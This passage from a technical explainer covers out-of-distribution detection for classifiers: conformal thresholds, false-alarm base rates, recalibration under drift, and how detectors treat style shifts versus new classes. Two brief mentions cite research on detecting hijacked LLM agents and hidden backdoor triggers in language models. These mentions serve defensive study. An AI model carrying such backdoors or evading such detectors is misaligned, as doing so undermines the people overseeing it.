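Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this prediction on about 530,000 pictures of house numbers. They split the pictures into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a 10% threshold from each set, and measured that threshold's false rejection rate on all the other pictures. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

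The table shows how the error shrinks with more data. The last column is a margin that the next part explains.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation, 5% target | Standard deviation, 1% target | 95% margin for all thresholds at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 20,000 | 0.15 points | 0.07 points | 1.0 point |

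Low targets need more data because the error is larger relative to the target. With 200 inputs and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores in the set.

### Guarantees and what they assume

Developers who need a guarantee can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(t) be the true share of ID inputs that score at most t, and F̂(t) the share in the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

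|F̂(t) − F(t)| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / 2n) for every t

With 200 inputs and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 9.6 percentage points. A developer whose threshold rejects 5% of the calibration set can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rejection rate is below about 15%. The margin is wide because it covers every threshold at once, so it holds even if the developer looks at the scores and then chooses a threshold.

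A developer who fixes a single target in advance can do better. Deng uses Samuel Wilks's 1941 method, which raises the threshold until the true rate of false rejections is below the target with 95% confidence. For 200 inputs and a 5% target, this means using the 196th lowest score instead of the 191st. The average false rejection rate then falls to 2.5%. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the higher threshold would lower the share of OOD inputs caught from 64% to 52%.

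For a very low target α, even the highest calibration score may be too low to use as the threshold. The chance that none of n ID inputs scores in the top α of the distribution is (1 − α)^n, and the method requires this chance to be at most 5%. That takes at least 59 calibration inputs for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Conformal p-values express the same idea for each input separately:

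p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as u(x)) / (n + 1)

If three of 200 calibration photographs score at least as high as a new one, the new photograph's p-value is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 2%. The argument about gaps shows that an ID input has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 5% or less, whichever score is used and however its values are distributed. Rejecting inputs with p-values of 5% or less gives the same decisions as using the 191st score as the threshold. But p-values can be compared across detectors, unlike raw scores such as an energy of −6 and a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.4.

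The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that hold for the developer's own calibration set with a chosen confidence. For example, with 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, they raise a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8%.

Conformal p-values require calibration inputs and future ID inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and the DKW inequality and Deng's method both assume independent draws of this kind. Collecting the calibration set in summer and deploying in winter would violate exchangeability. So can calibrating on 200 frames from one video, which contain far less information than 200 separate photographs. For this reason, Deng recommends treating images from the same production batch as one unit.

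### Why most alarms can be false

A p-value of 2% means that about 2% of ID inputs would look at least this unusual. It isn't the probability that the input is ID, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 photographs and 1% of them are OOD. Its detector catches 80% of OOD inputs and falsely rejects 5% of ID inputs:

| | Total | Reject | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
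| OOD | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, or 14%. In general, if π is again the share of OOD inputs, d the share of them that the detector catches and f the false rejection rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Such a detector may still be worth using, because it reduces the share of OOD inputs among the predictions that users see from 1% to 0.2%. If a rejection only triggers a slower automatic check, 495 unnecessary checks may be acceptable. If a person has to investigate each rejection, they will find nothing six times out of seven. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold based on the number of alerts staff can handle.

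AUROC hides this problem because it compares one random OOD input with one random ID input, as if the two were equally common. The share π never enters the calculation, so the same detector, with the same AUROC, gives very different alarms in different streams:

| Share of OOD inputs | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 94% |
| 17% (one OOD input for every five ID inputs) | 76% |
| 1% | 14% |
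| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The second row uses the same mix as the tests in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). A detector that looks reliable in those tests could produce mostly false alarms in a product where new classes are rare.

Even a score with a high AUROC may have no good threshold when OOD inputs are rare. The likelihood ratio in the bell-curve example has an AUROC of 92%. If 1% of inputs are OOD, lowering its false rejection rate to 0.1% would make 58% of rejections correct, but the detector would then catch only 14% of OOD inputs.

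Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised the problem in 2016 and also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. This measure depends on the base rate in the test set. In their test of CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, 67% of the images were OOD, so guessing would score 67%. A developer can learn little from their result of 97% about a stream in which 1% of the images are OOD.

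Security researchers met the same difficulty earlier. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting computer intrusions requires a very low false alarm rate because intrusions are rare, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested ways to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 88%, but with attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one.

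### When the false rejection rate drifts

The 14% figure assumes that the false rejection rate stays at 5%. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested this assumption in 96 settings with images, text and scanned documents, using nearest-neighbour distance as the score. Thresholds meant to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% of the ID test data. Thresholds set on held-out test data instead rejected 10.0%.

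The 19.4% came from calibrating on training data, which the first step of the standard procedure rules out. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between the training and test data, and found that the features varied by different amounts in the two sets. But some settings use datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test photographs come from the same source. In those settings, the gap more likely arose because the developers had already fitted the network and the detector to the training photographs. Holding out a calibration set would remove this part of the error.

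A threshold set on held-out data can become invalid if the inputs change after deployment. In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector of fake speech to genuine recordings only. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out genuine recordings, so the detector should have rejected about 1% of such recordings. It rejected 0.6% of further genuine recordings from the same benchmark, but 20.2% of those from a later benchmark with different source material and audio compression.

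### Resetting the threshold without labels

The simplest repair is to recompute the percentile from the inputs the system is now receiving. Nobody has labelled these inputs, so OOD inputs are mixed in. OOD inputs tend to have the highest scores, so they push the percentile up, and the system then accepts more of them.

Niekurzak and colleagues measured the effect on the original benchmark. Resetting the threshold to the 99th percentile caught 70.7% of fakes when the stream used to reset it contained no fakes, but 17.2% when 5% of the stream was fake. Most of the loss occurs because a rule that rejects 1% of a stream can catch at most a fifth of the fakes if they make up 5% of it.

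Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the same pattern for conformal p-values. Outliers in the calibration data usually make the false rejection rate lower than intended, and the detector misses more outliers. The false rejection rate can instead be higher than intended if the outliers in the calibration data have lower scores than ordinary inputs.

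Niekurzak and colleagues also tried a reset that a few fakes can't easily distort. They measured how far the original threshold lay above the median score, in units of the typical spread, and placed the new threshold at the same relative distance above the stream's median. This caught 62% of fakes when they made up 5% of the stream and 57% when they made up 10%, but only 5% when they made up half.

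On the later benchmark, no threshold was good enough. Resetting it brought false rejections back to about 1%, but the detector then caught only 1.5% of fakes. Choosing the threshold with labels gave the same result. So many genuine recordings now had very high scores that the detector no longer reliably ranked fakes above them. A change in the inputs doesn't always ruin the ranking. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector of hidden triggers in language models, found that a change in the type of prompt moved the normal scores but left them mostly separate from the triggered ones, so a new threshold was enough.

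Balachandran's method, CDC, tries to correct for the OOD inputs in the stream by estimating how many there are:

1. Compute a p-value for each recent input, using the old calibration set. If ID inputs haven't changed, half of them should have p-values above 50%, while most OOD inputs should have low ones. A shortage of high p-values therefore gives an estimate of the OOD share.
2. Add a margin for sampling error, to get a cautious estimate π_up.
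3. For a target rate α, set the threshold so that it rejects at most a share α(1 − π_up) of the stream, with a further margin from the DKW inequality.

For example, if 1,900 of 4,000 recent inputs have p-values above 50%, about 3,800 are ID and the OOD share is about 5%. With a 10% target and no margins, the method rejects the top 9.5% of the stream, or 380 inputs. Even if all 380 were ID, they would be only 10% of the ID inputs, so the rule needs no assumption about which rejected inputs are OOD. Margins with δ = 5% would lower the rejected share to about 6.9%.

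If the scores of ID inputs have risen since calibration, fewer of them have high p-values, and the method counts some of this drift as OOD inputs. Its estimate of the OOD share rises and it rejects less, which errs toward fewer false rejections. The estimate can still be too low if many OOD inputs have scores typical of ID inputs, so the guarantee requires drift to raise the estimate at least as much as these inputs lower it. Operators who don't want to rely on this can supply a maximum OOD share themselves.

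Balachandran tested the method on 1,695 streams with at most 10% OOD inputs where the old threshold was clearly rejecting too many inputs. The false rejection rate was below the 10% target in every stream and averaged 4.2%. But in the median stream, the method caught only 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labelled ID data. Part of that loss comes from the safety margins, which on average left more than half of the permitted false rejections unused.

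### Two worlds with the same scores

Any method that guarantees a false rejection rate without labels must incur some of the loss. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations that produce identical scores.

Suppose the old threshold rejects 10% of ID inputs, and the system now receives 10,000 photographs, of which 1,450 exceed it. There are two possible explanations:

- **Harmless drift.** All 10,000 photographs show cats and dogs, but more of them look unusual than before, perhaps because owners have started dressing up their pets.
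- **New classes.** The cats and dogs look the same as before, and 950 of the 9,500 exceed the threshold as usual. The other 500 photographs show foxes, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the most unusual 10% of cats and dogs.

In the first world, the system may reject only 1,000 photographs, so it has to raise the threshold until 450 of the 1,450 above the old one fall below it. A method that uses only the scores must do the same in the second world, because the scores are identical. The foxes' scores are distributed like those of the other photographs above the old threshold, so the system rejects only 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of the foxes. Someone who knew it was the second world would have left the threshold alone and rejected every fox.

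For a target rate α and an OOD share π, the ceiling on detection is

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

With a 10% target, it is 92% when 1% of inputs are OOD, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%.

This limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case. Real OOD inputs seldom have exactly the same scores as the most unusual ID inputs, and in some of Balachandran's streams the recalibrated threshold did better than the ceiling. So the median of 67% being close to 69% doesn't show that the method is nearly optimal. The proof also takes the score as given, but a better score might separate a dog in a costume from a fox, since they look different.

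Labeling a few of the rejected photographs would distinguish the two worlds. In the first, every rejected photograph shows a cat or a dog, while in the second, about a third of the 1,000 rejected photographs show foxes. In the second world, a person who looked at 20 of them at random would have about a 0.02% chance of seeing no fox.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) builds this kind of checking into the system. People label every rejected input and a small random share of the accepted ones. To estimate the miss rate (the title's "false positives" are OOD inputs that the system accepts), the method gives extra weight to each OOD input found in that random share, which accounts for the accepted inputs that nobody checked. It then adjusts the threshold to keep the miss rate below a limit, allowing for sampling error. *ASAT* (2025) extends the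 approach by updating the score as well.

Estimating the miss rate this way is slow when OOD inputs are rare. In the example with 10,000 photographs, the detector accepted 9,425, including 20 OOD inputs. Labelling 1% of the accepted photographs would mean checking about 94 per batch, and on average only one batch in five would reveal a miss. If the inputs change in the meantime, the older labels no longer represent the current inputs. *ASAT*'s guarantee assumes stable conditions, and the paper suggests watching for changes and restarting the estimate after each one.

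## What detectors do when appearance changes but the class does not

A pencil sketch of a dog belongs to a known class, but its style is absent from the cat-and-dog classifier's training data. Under the label-disjoint definition, the system should accept the sketch. Detectors often reject images like this, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault or a useful warning.

### The case for accepting and the case for rejecting

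According to *COOkeD* (2025), researchers usually treat images of known classes as in-distribution (ID) even when their lighting, style or quality changes, because the classifier should be able to label them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the OpenOOD benchmark, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

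The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a minority of researchers who want systems to reject covariate-shifted inputs because classifiers usually do much worse on them. *DisCoPatch* (2025) applies this argument even to subtle changes, such as different camera settings. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) adds that in some specialised imaging systems, a change in image quality can mean that the equipment has failed.

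*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single yes-or-no variable for both kinds of shift. The system should make no prediction for a new class, and it should reject a low-confidence prediction for a known class in a new style. Because a model generally can't distinguish these cases, the method estimates only whether the input came from the training distribution.

Accuracy falls when appearance changes. When Long and colleagues used CLIP to label ImageNet photographs, it was right on 70% of ordinary ones and 44% of corrupted ones. But rejecting every corrupted photograph would also discard the 44% that CLIP labelled correctly. Rejecting images of a new class loses no correct labels, because the classifier can't label any of them correctly. The fall in accuracy is therefore a reason to reject only the shifted images that the classifier gets wrong, which is failure detection.

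Part of the disagreement comes from using detectors for different purposes. Wang and colleagues imagine a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars by day and must now work at night. Every night-time frame is shifted, so a rule that rejected shifted frames would reject all of them until morning. An alarm that signalled the change could instead make the car slow down while it keeps using the system's predictions.

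Viviers and colleagues built a detector for changes in appearance. It separates each image into a slightly blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes, then learns which detail normally accompanies which blurred image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC rose from 66% for the mildest corruptions to 82% for the most severe. A generative model known for detecting new classes averaged 57% on the same images. A developer who wants warnings of both new classes and changes in appearance may therefore need two detectors.

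### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* turns the case for accepting into a test. Its ID test images include ordinary images and covariate-shifted images of the known classes, and the detector has to separate both from new classes. The paper introduces three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Training images | Shifted images to accept | Examples of new classes to reject |
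| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIGITS | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers, postal digits | Letters, clothing, scenes |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | Other CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classes |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from one region of Spain | Chest X-rays from two other sources | CT scans, X-rays of hands |

Adding the shifted digits caused a large fall in MSP's AUROC. The last column of the next table gives the result for a score that uses only style, on the ordinary test:

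| Out-of-distribution (OOD) images | MSP, ordinary test | MSP, full-spectrum test | Style score, ordinary test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 89% | 33% | 99.8% |
| Clothing | 99% | 40% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99% | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| Photographs of scenes | 98% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The OOD images are the same in both tests, so the fall comes entirely from the digits added to the ID side. The added digits make up 78% of the ID images, and AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. With letters as the OOD images, an AUROC of 89% on the ordinary digits and 33% overall implies about 17% on the shifted digits. The detector therefore scored a house number or postal digit as more likely to be OOD than a letter in about five out of six comparisons.

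These shifts are severe. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits probably misreads many house numbers, so a cautious operator might want to reject them. The size of the drop also depends on how many shifted images the benchmark includes.

The style score uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics reflect properties such as contrast and texture and carry little information about what an image shows. The score still beat MSP on every OOD set in the ordinary MNIST test, so a near-perfect result on that test is no evidence that a detector can recognise new classes.

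The paper's own score, SEM, tries to remove style. It estimates one density from the network's last features, which contain both meaning and style, and another from the first-layer statistics:

u(x) = log p(style) − log p(last features)

If meaning and style are independent, the style terms cancel and the score depends only on meaning. This score is another likelihood ratio with a stand-in for the missing OOD distribution. It assumes that OOD inputs have the same styles as ID inputs but can have any meaning.

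On the full-spectrum digits, SEM's average AUROC for letters and clothing was 88%, compared with 36% for MSP. But cancelling out style removes a useful clue when new classes look different. On the ordinary test, SEM reached only 77% on pictures of textures, compared with 99% for MSP.

In the COVID benchmark, MSP had an AUROC of 11% when the OOD images were CT scans, so it usually ranked the ID chest X-rays as more OOD than the CT scans. SEM reached 99.5%. But some hospitals might prefer to reject the shifted X-rays, as with the new scanner discussed earlier.

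*OpenOOD v1.5* extended full-spectrum testing to ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues report that every method they tried had significant difficulty with it. Training on artificially altered images helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that training on examples of outliers can improve new-class detection but make the classifier worse on covariate-shifted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still used full-spectrum tests, and a version of ASH did best on the ImageNet ones.

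### Sketches of known classes against photographs of new ones

Full-spectrum results combine ordinary and shifted ID images in one number. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky kept them apart, using the ImageNet-OOD set that they had built to have new classes but little change in style. They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Four of the scores are new here:

- **ViM** combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features.
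- **Max-Cosine** compares the direction of the features with the direction that the last layer associates with each class.
- **ReAct** caps unusually high activations before computing a score.
- **ASH-B** is a variant of ASH.

In the first three columns of results, the ID images are covariate-shifted and the OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD. The corrupted photographs have added noise, blur or similar damage, and the renditions include paintings, cartoons, origami and tattoos. In the last two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. OpenImage-O is an older collection of new classes from a different source. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the 13 networks:

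| Score | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary photographs vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary photographs vs ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 46.4% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 41.0% | 40.4% | 52.3% | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 38.9% | 51.5% | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 38.0% | 36.3% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 80.7% |
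| ASH-B | 41.8% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ViM | 31.8% | 35.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ReAct | 36.9% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.7% | 37.8% | 43.6% | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.3% | 36.9% | 39.7% | 76.0% | 59.3% |

Every score has an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than chance, for both sketches and renditions. MSP is the least affected by style, but with MSP a photograph of a new class scores as more likely to be OOD than a sketch of a known class only 46.4% of the time. With the Mahalanobis distance the figure is 30.7%, so a sketch of a dog usually scores as more likely to be OOD than a photograph of something outside the 1,000 classes.

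The last two columns show that newer scores had little or no advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where the best alternative, Max-Cosine, led MSP by only 0.9. In a separate test on one ResNet-50, the older OpenMax's lead over MSP also shrank, from 3.4 points to 1.0.

The images that the scores rank differently suggest a reason. Many of the images that ViM ranked as OOD but MSP ranked as familiar resembled textures. The same comparison for ASH-B turned up images containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more images of these kinds than ImageNet-OOD, so a score that reacts to texture or text gets credit on OpenImage-O for finding new classes.

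The comparison is limited because ImageNet-OOD contains no plants or animals and all 13 networks were convolutional. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on a transformer in the OpenOOD results described earlier, so the ranking of the scores might change with other networks.

*ClusterMine* (2025) suggests how much the results depend on the model. It also compared sketches of known classes with ImageNet-OOD, using a large CLIP model. The simplest score tested, a counterpart of MSP for vision-language models, reached 86%, and a score with negative labels reached 90%. The model was trained on web images, which probably included many drawings, so sketches were less of a change for it than for a network trained only on ImageNet.

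### Correct answers that the detector discards

An AUROC below 50% doesn't say whether the rejected sketches matter. If the classifier mislabels them all, rejecting them does no harm. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky checked this by setting each score's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counting how many correctly labelled images the same threshold would reject:

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
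| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Maximum logit | 18% | 66% | 59% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| ReAct | 27% | 74% | 68% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbour | 58% | 92% | 83% |

The classifier had labelled every one of these images correctly, so low accuracy can't justify rejecting them. With the energy score, a user who submitted a painting or cartoon that the classifier recognised would get no answer 61% of the time. MSP and energy perform almost equally on ordinary photographs, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to prefer either.

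A single photograph of an ostrich shows how small the change can be. The classifier labelled it correctly with a confidence of about 100%, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. The researchers then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier was still right, with a confidence of 98%, but the rankings fell by different amounts:

| Score | Share of ImageNet-OOD that looks less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
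| --- | --- |
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

At the thresholds in the previous table, MSP and energy would still accept the zoomed ostrich, while ViM and ReAct would reject it. This is one image, chosen as an illustration, so it can't show how often zooming has this effect.

Renditions might score highly simply because they differ more from the training images. To test this more systematically, the researchers measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided the renditions and the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance, then calculated how well each score separated every group from ordinary photographs. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions better than new classes even at similar distances. For energy, the fitted lines started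 at about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tested seven scores on ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has no known classes, so nothing is ID or OOD for it. They argue that a well-behaved detector should therefore have an AUROC of about 50% on any pair of image sets with such a network.

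On ImageNet-OOD, the scores' AUROCs did stay close to 50%. But the scores flagged severely blurred photographs as OOD, with AUROCs above 50%, and ranked very noisy photographs as more familiar than ordinary ones. They also tended to rank renditions as familiar. Results were similar for two other kinds of convolutional network, except that ViM passed the test on one of them.

Even a random network should give different outputs for smooth and noisy images, since its layers still add up and compare neighbouring pixels. The test shows that an AUROC above 50% on blurred images needn't reflect anything learned from the training data, but it doesn't show that trained networks detect renditions for the same reason. They rank renditions as unfamiliar, while untrained networks rank them as familiar, so training must have changed the response.

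The untrained networks did not separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet, which also supports the claim that ImageNet-OOD involves little covariate shift. If its photographs had differed from ordinary ImageNet photographs in some simple way, such as being blurrier, the networks would probably have separated the two sets.

### When both shifts come in degrees

Long and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with their 64 groups of ImageNet-21K images, sorted by eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift. They found that semantic shift was the main influence on detection. They fitted a line to each detector's AUROC across the levels, and its slope gives the average change per level. Negative numbers mean that detection got worse:

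| Score | Semantic shift, photographs | Covariate shift, photographs | Semantic shift, generated images | Covariate shift, generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | +5.6 points | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

With photographs, each level of semantic shift raised MSP's AUROC by about 5.6 points, while each level of covariate shift lowered it by 2 points. An unusual appearance made these images harder to detect as out-of-distribution, probably because it obscured the features that would have shown the object was unfamiliar. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, responded much less to semantic shift in the photographs than the other scores in the table did.

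The two studies tested different images. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs similar in style to those in ImageNet-1K, and its semantic and covariate shifts tend to occur together. Of about 1.0 million images at the lowest level of semantic shift, only nine were at the second-highest level of covariate shift and none at the highest. A sketch of a known class combines low semantic shift with high covariate shift, so these images couldn't be used to test how detectors would treat one.

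To fill the gap, Long and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate images in 51 styles, such as stained glass, pixel art and cut paper, with 5,000 images in every group. On these images, greater covariate shift raised AUROC for most detectors. Appearance affected the Mahalanobis distance slightly more than meaning did. Long and colleagues think a moderate change of style hides an object's identity, while an extreme change is so noticeable that the detector treats the style itself as OOD.

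This brings the results closer to those on sketches, and in both studies the Mahalanobis distance was more sensitive to style than MSP was. However, Long and colleagues suspect that detectors can partly distinguish generated images from real ones, which would raise AUROC even for familiar objects.

### One result with two interpretations

Wang and colleagues tested scores on both kinds of shift but counted the detection of covariate shift as a success. For a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on ImageNet, their AUROCs were:

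| Score | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 65% | 81% | 80% | 75% |
| Maximum logit | 68% | 87% | 80% | 75% |
| Energy | 68% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

The ID images here are always ordinary photographs, so a high number in the first two columns means the score separates shifted images of known classes from ordinary ones. Maximum logit and energy beat MSP by about six points on renditions but by almost nothing on new classes. Partly because of such results, Wang and colleagues recommend these two scores, which keep information about the size of the features.

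The measurements agree with those on ImageNet-OOD, where energy also matched MSP on new classes and reacted more strongly to renditions. The studies differ only on whether that stronger reaction is good. Energy is better if the system should warn of any change, but its extra six points mean more false rejections if the system should accept a painting of a dog.

Wang and colleagues also examined activations in a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other six classes produced nearly the same peak activations as familiar images in the early layers, and differences appeared only in later layers. Pictures of house numbers produced very different activations even in the early layers. This fits the finding that first-layer statistics were enough to solve the ordinary MNIST test. A change of style can affect the whole network, including early layers that a new class in a familiar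 style barely changes.

Outlier-aware accuracy is a proposed compromise. It counts an accepted image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image only if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 66.1%, maximum logit 65.8% and energy 65.5%. So the small advantage of the newer scores, maximum logit and energy, disappears when a detector gets no credit for rejecting images the classifier would have labelled correctly.

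### Separating the two shifts in a test

Many OOD test sets contain both new classes and a new style. *COOkeD* notes that far-OOD sets usually do, and that this makes them easier. The resulting AUROC can be very misleading, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For detector A, a new class raises the average score by 1 and a change from photographs to sketches raises it by 2. Detector B reacts only to sketches, again by 2, and can't recognise new classes at all. Their AUROCs would be:

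| ID images | OOD images | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of known classes | Photographs of new classes | 76% | 50% |
| Photographs of known classes | Sketches of new classes | 98% | 92% |
| Sketches of known classes | Photographs of new classes | 24% | 8% |
| Sketches of known classes | Sketches of new classes | 76% | 50% |

The second row is the usual far-OOD test. A result of 92% shows that the detector can distinguish that OOD set from that ID set, which is useful if the deployed system will receive the same mixture. It doesn't show that the detector can find new classes, since detector B gets 92% without that ability, or how many sketches of known classes the system will reject. The third row doesn't measure new-class detection any better, because style now works against the detector. Detector A has some ability to recognise new classes, but its AUROC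 is only 24%.

Hsu and colleagues compared several of these cases using DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in photographs, sketches and other styles. They treated photographs of one group of classes as ID. New classes in photographs were the hardest to detect, and new classes in other styles were the easiest, as the calculation for detector A would suggest.

A test that isolates new-class detection should use ID and OOD images of the same style, as in the first and last rows. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with ImageNet-FS-X, which changes the appearance of known and new classes in matching ways. Both rows are necessary because real detectors may not behave as regularly as detector A. For example, severe damage to an image could hide the differences between classes as well as change the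 style. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) covers such cases by applying 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur and snow, to images of both known and new classes.

Comparing ordinary and shifted images of known classes in a separate test would measure a detector's sensitivity to style. Researchers who want to accept shifted images would look for an AUROC near 50%, while those who want to flag them would look for a high one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports this kind of test for many existing detectors and counts high values as success, so there is still no agreement on which result is better. Reporting the results for shifted images and new classes separately would let both groups use the same benchmark.

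Developers can also check a new test set for differences in style before using it, by running a score based only on first-layer statistics or an ordinary score on an untrained network. If either one separates the known classes from the new ones, as the style score did with digits and letters, a detector could do well on the test without recognising any new class. A result near 50% would be reassuring, but these simple checks could miss subtler differences that a trained network would pick up.

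## When uncertainty about known labels misses a new class

Matching the style of known and new classes makes a test fairer, but a detector can still fail it for another reason. Most of the scores described so far come from a classifier trained only to choose between known labels, so they measure uncertainty about which known label is right. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty. The decision to reject a photograph depends instead on whether any known label is right.

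Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists four threats to a classifier. An input's features may be ambiguous, similar training examples may have noisy labels, there may be few similar training examples, or the input's class may be absent from the training data. Ambiguous features and noisy labels both create label uncertainty, but a missing class may not.

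### Two photographs that MSP ranks the wrong way round

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier also receives photographs of foxes, and someone knows the true probability q of each animal for each photograph. Even a perfect classifier leaves foxes out of its calculation:

p_cat = q_cat / (q_cat + q_dog) = q_cat / (1 − q_fox)

| Photograph | True probability of cat, dog, fox | Classifier's output for cat, dog | MSP | 1 − MSP |
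| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Photograph A almost certainly shows a known animal, but the classifier can't tell which one. Photograph B probably shows a fox, which is a new class, but if it doesn't, it is much more likely to show a cat than a dog. Hsu and colleagues explain overconfidence by dividing the probability that an image shows a particular known class by the probability that it shows any known class. If these are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier's confidence is 0.9, even though the image probably shows something new. Their method therefore gives the network separate outputs for the numerator and denominator.

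If a false rejection and a miss are equally costly, the system should reject a photograph when the probability of a fox exceeds 50%. It should accept A and reject B. No threshold on 1 − MSP does both:

| Threshold | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | Rejected (wrong) | Rejected |
| From 0.1 to just under 0.5 | Rejected (wrong) | Accepted (wrong) |
| 0.5 or higher | Accepted | Accepted (wrong) |

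Better training can't fix this, because the classifier's probabilities are already exactly right for a world that contains only cats and dogs.

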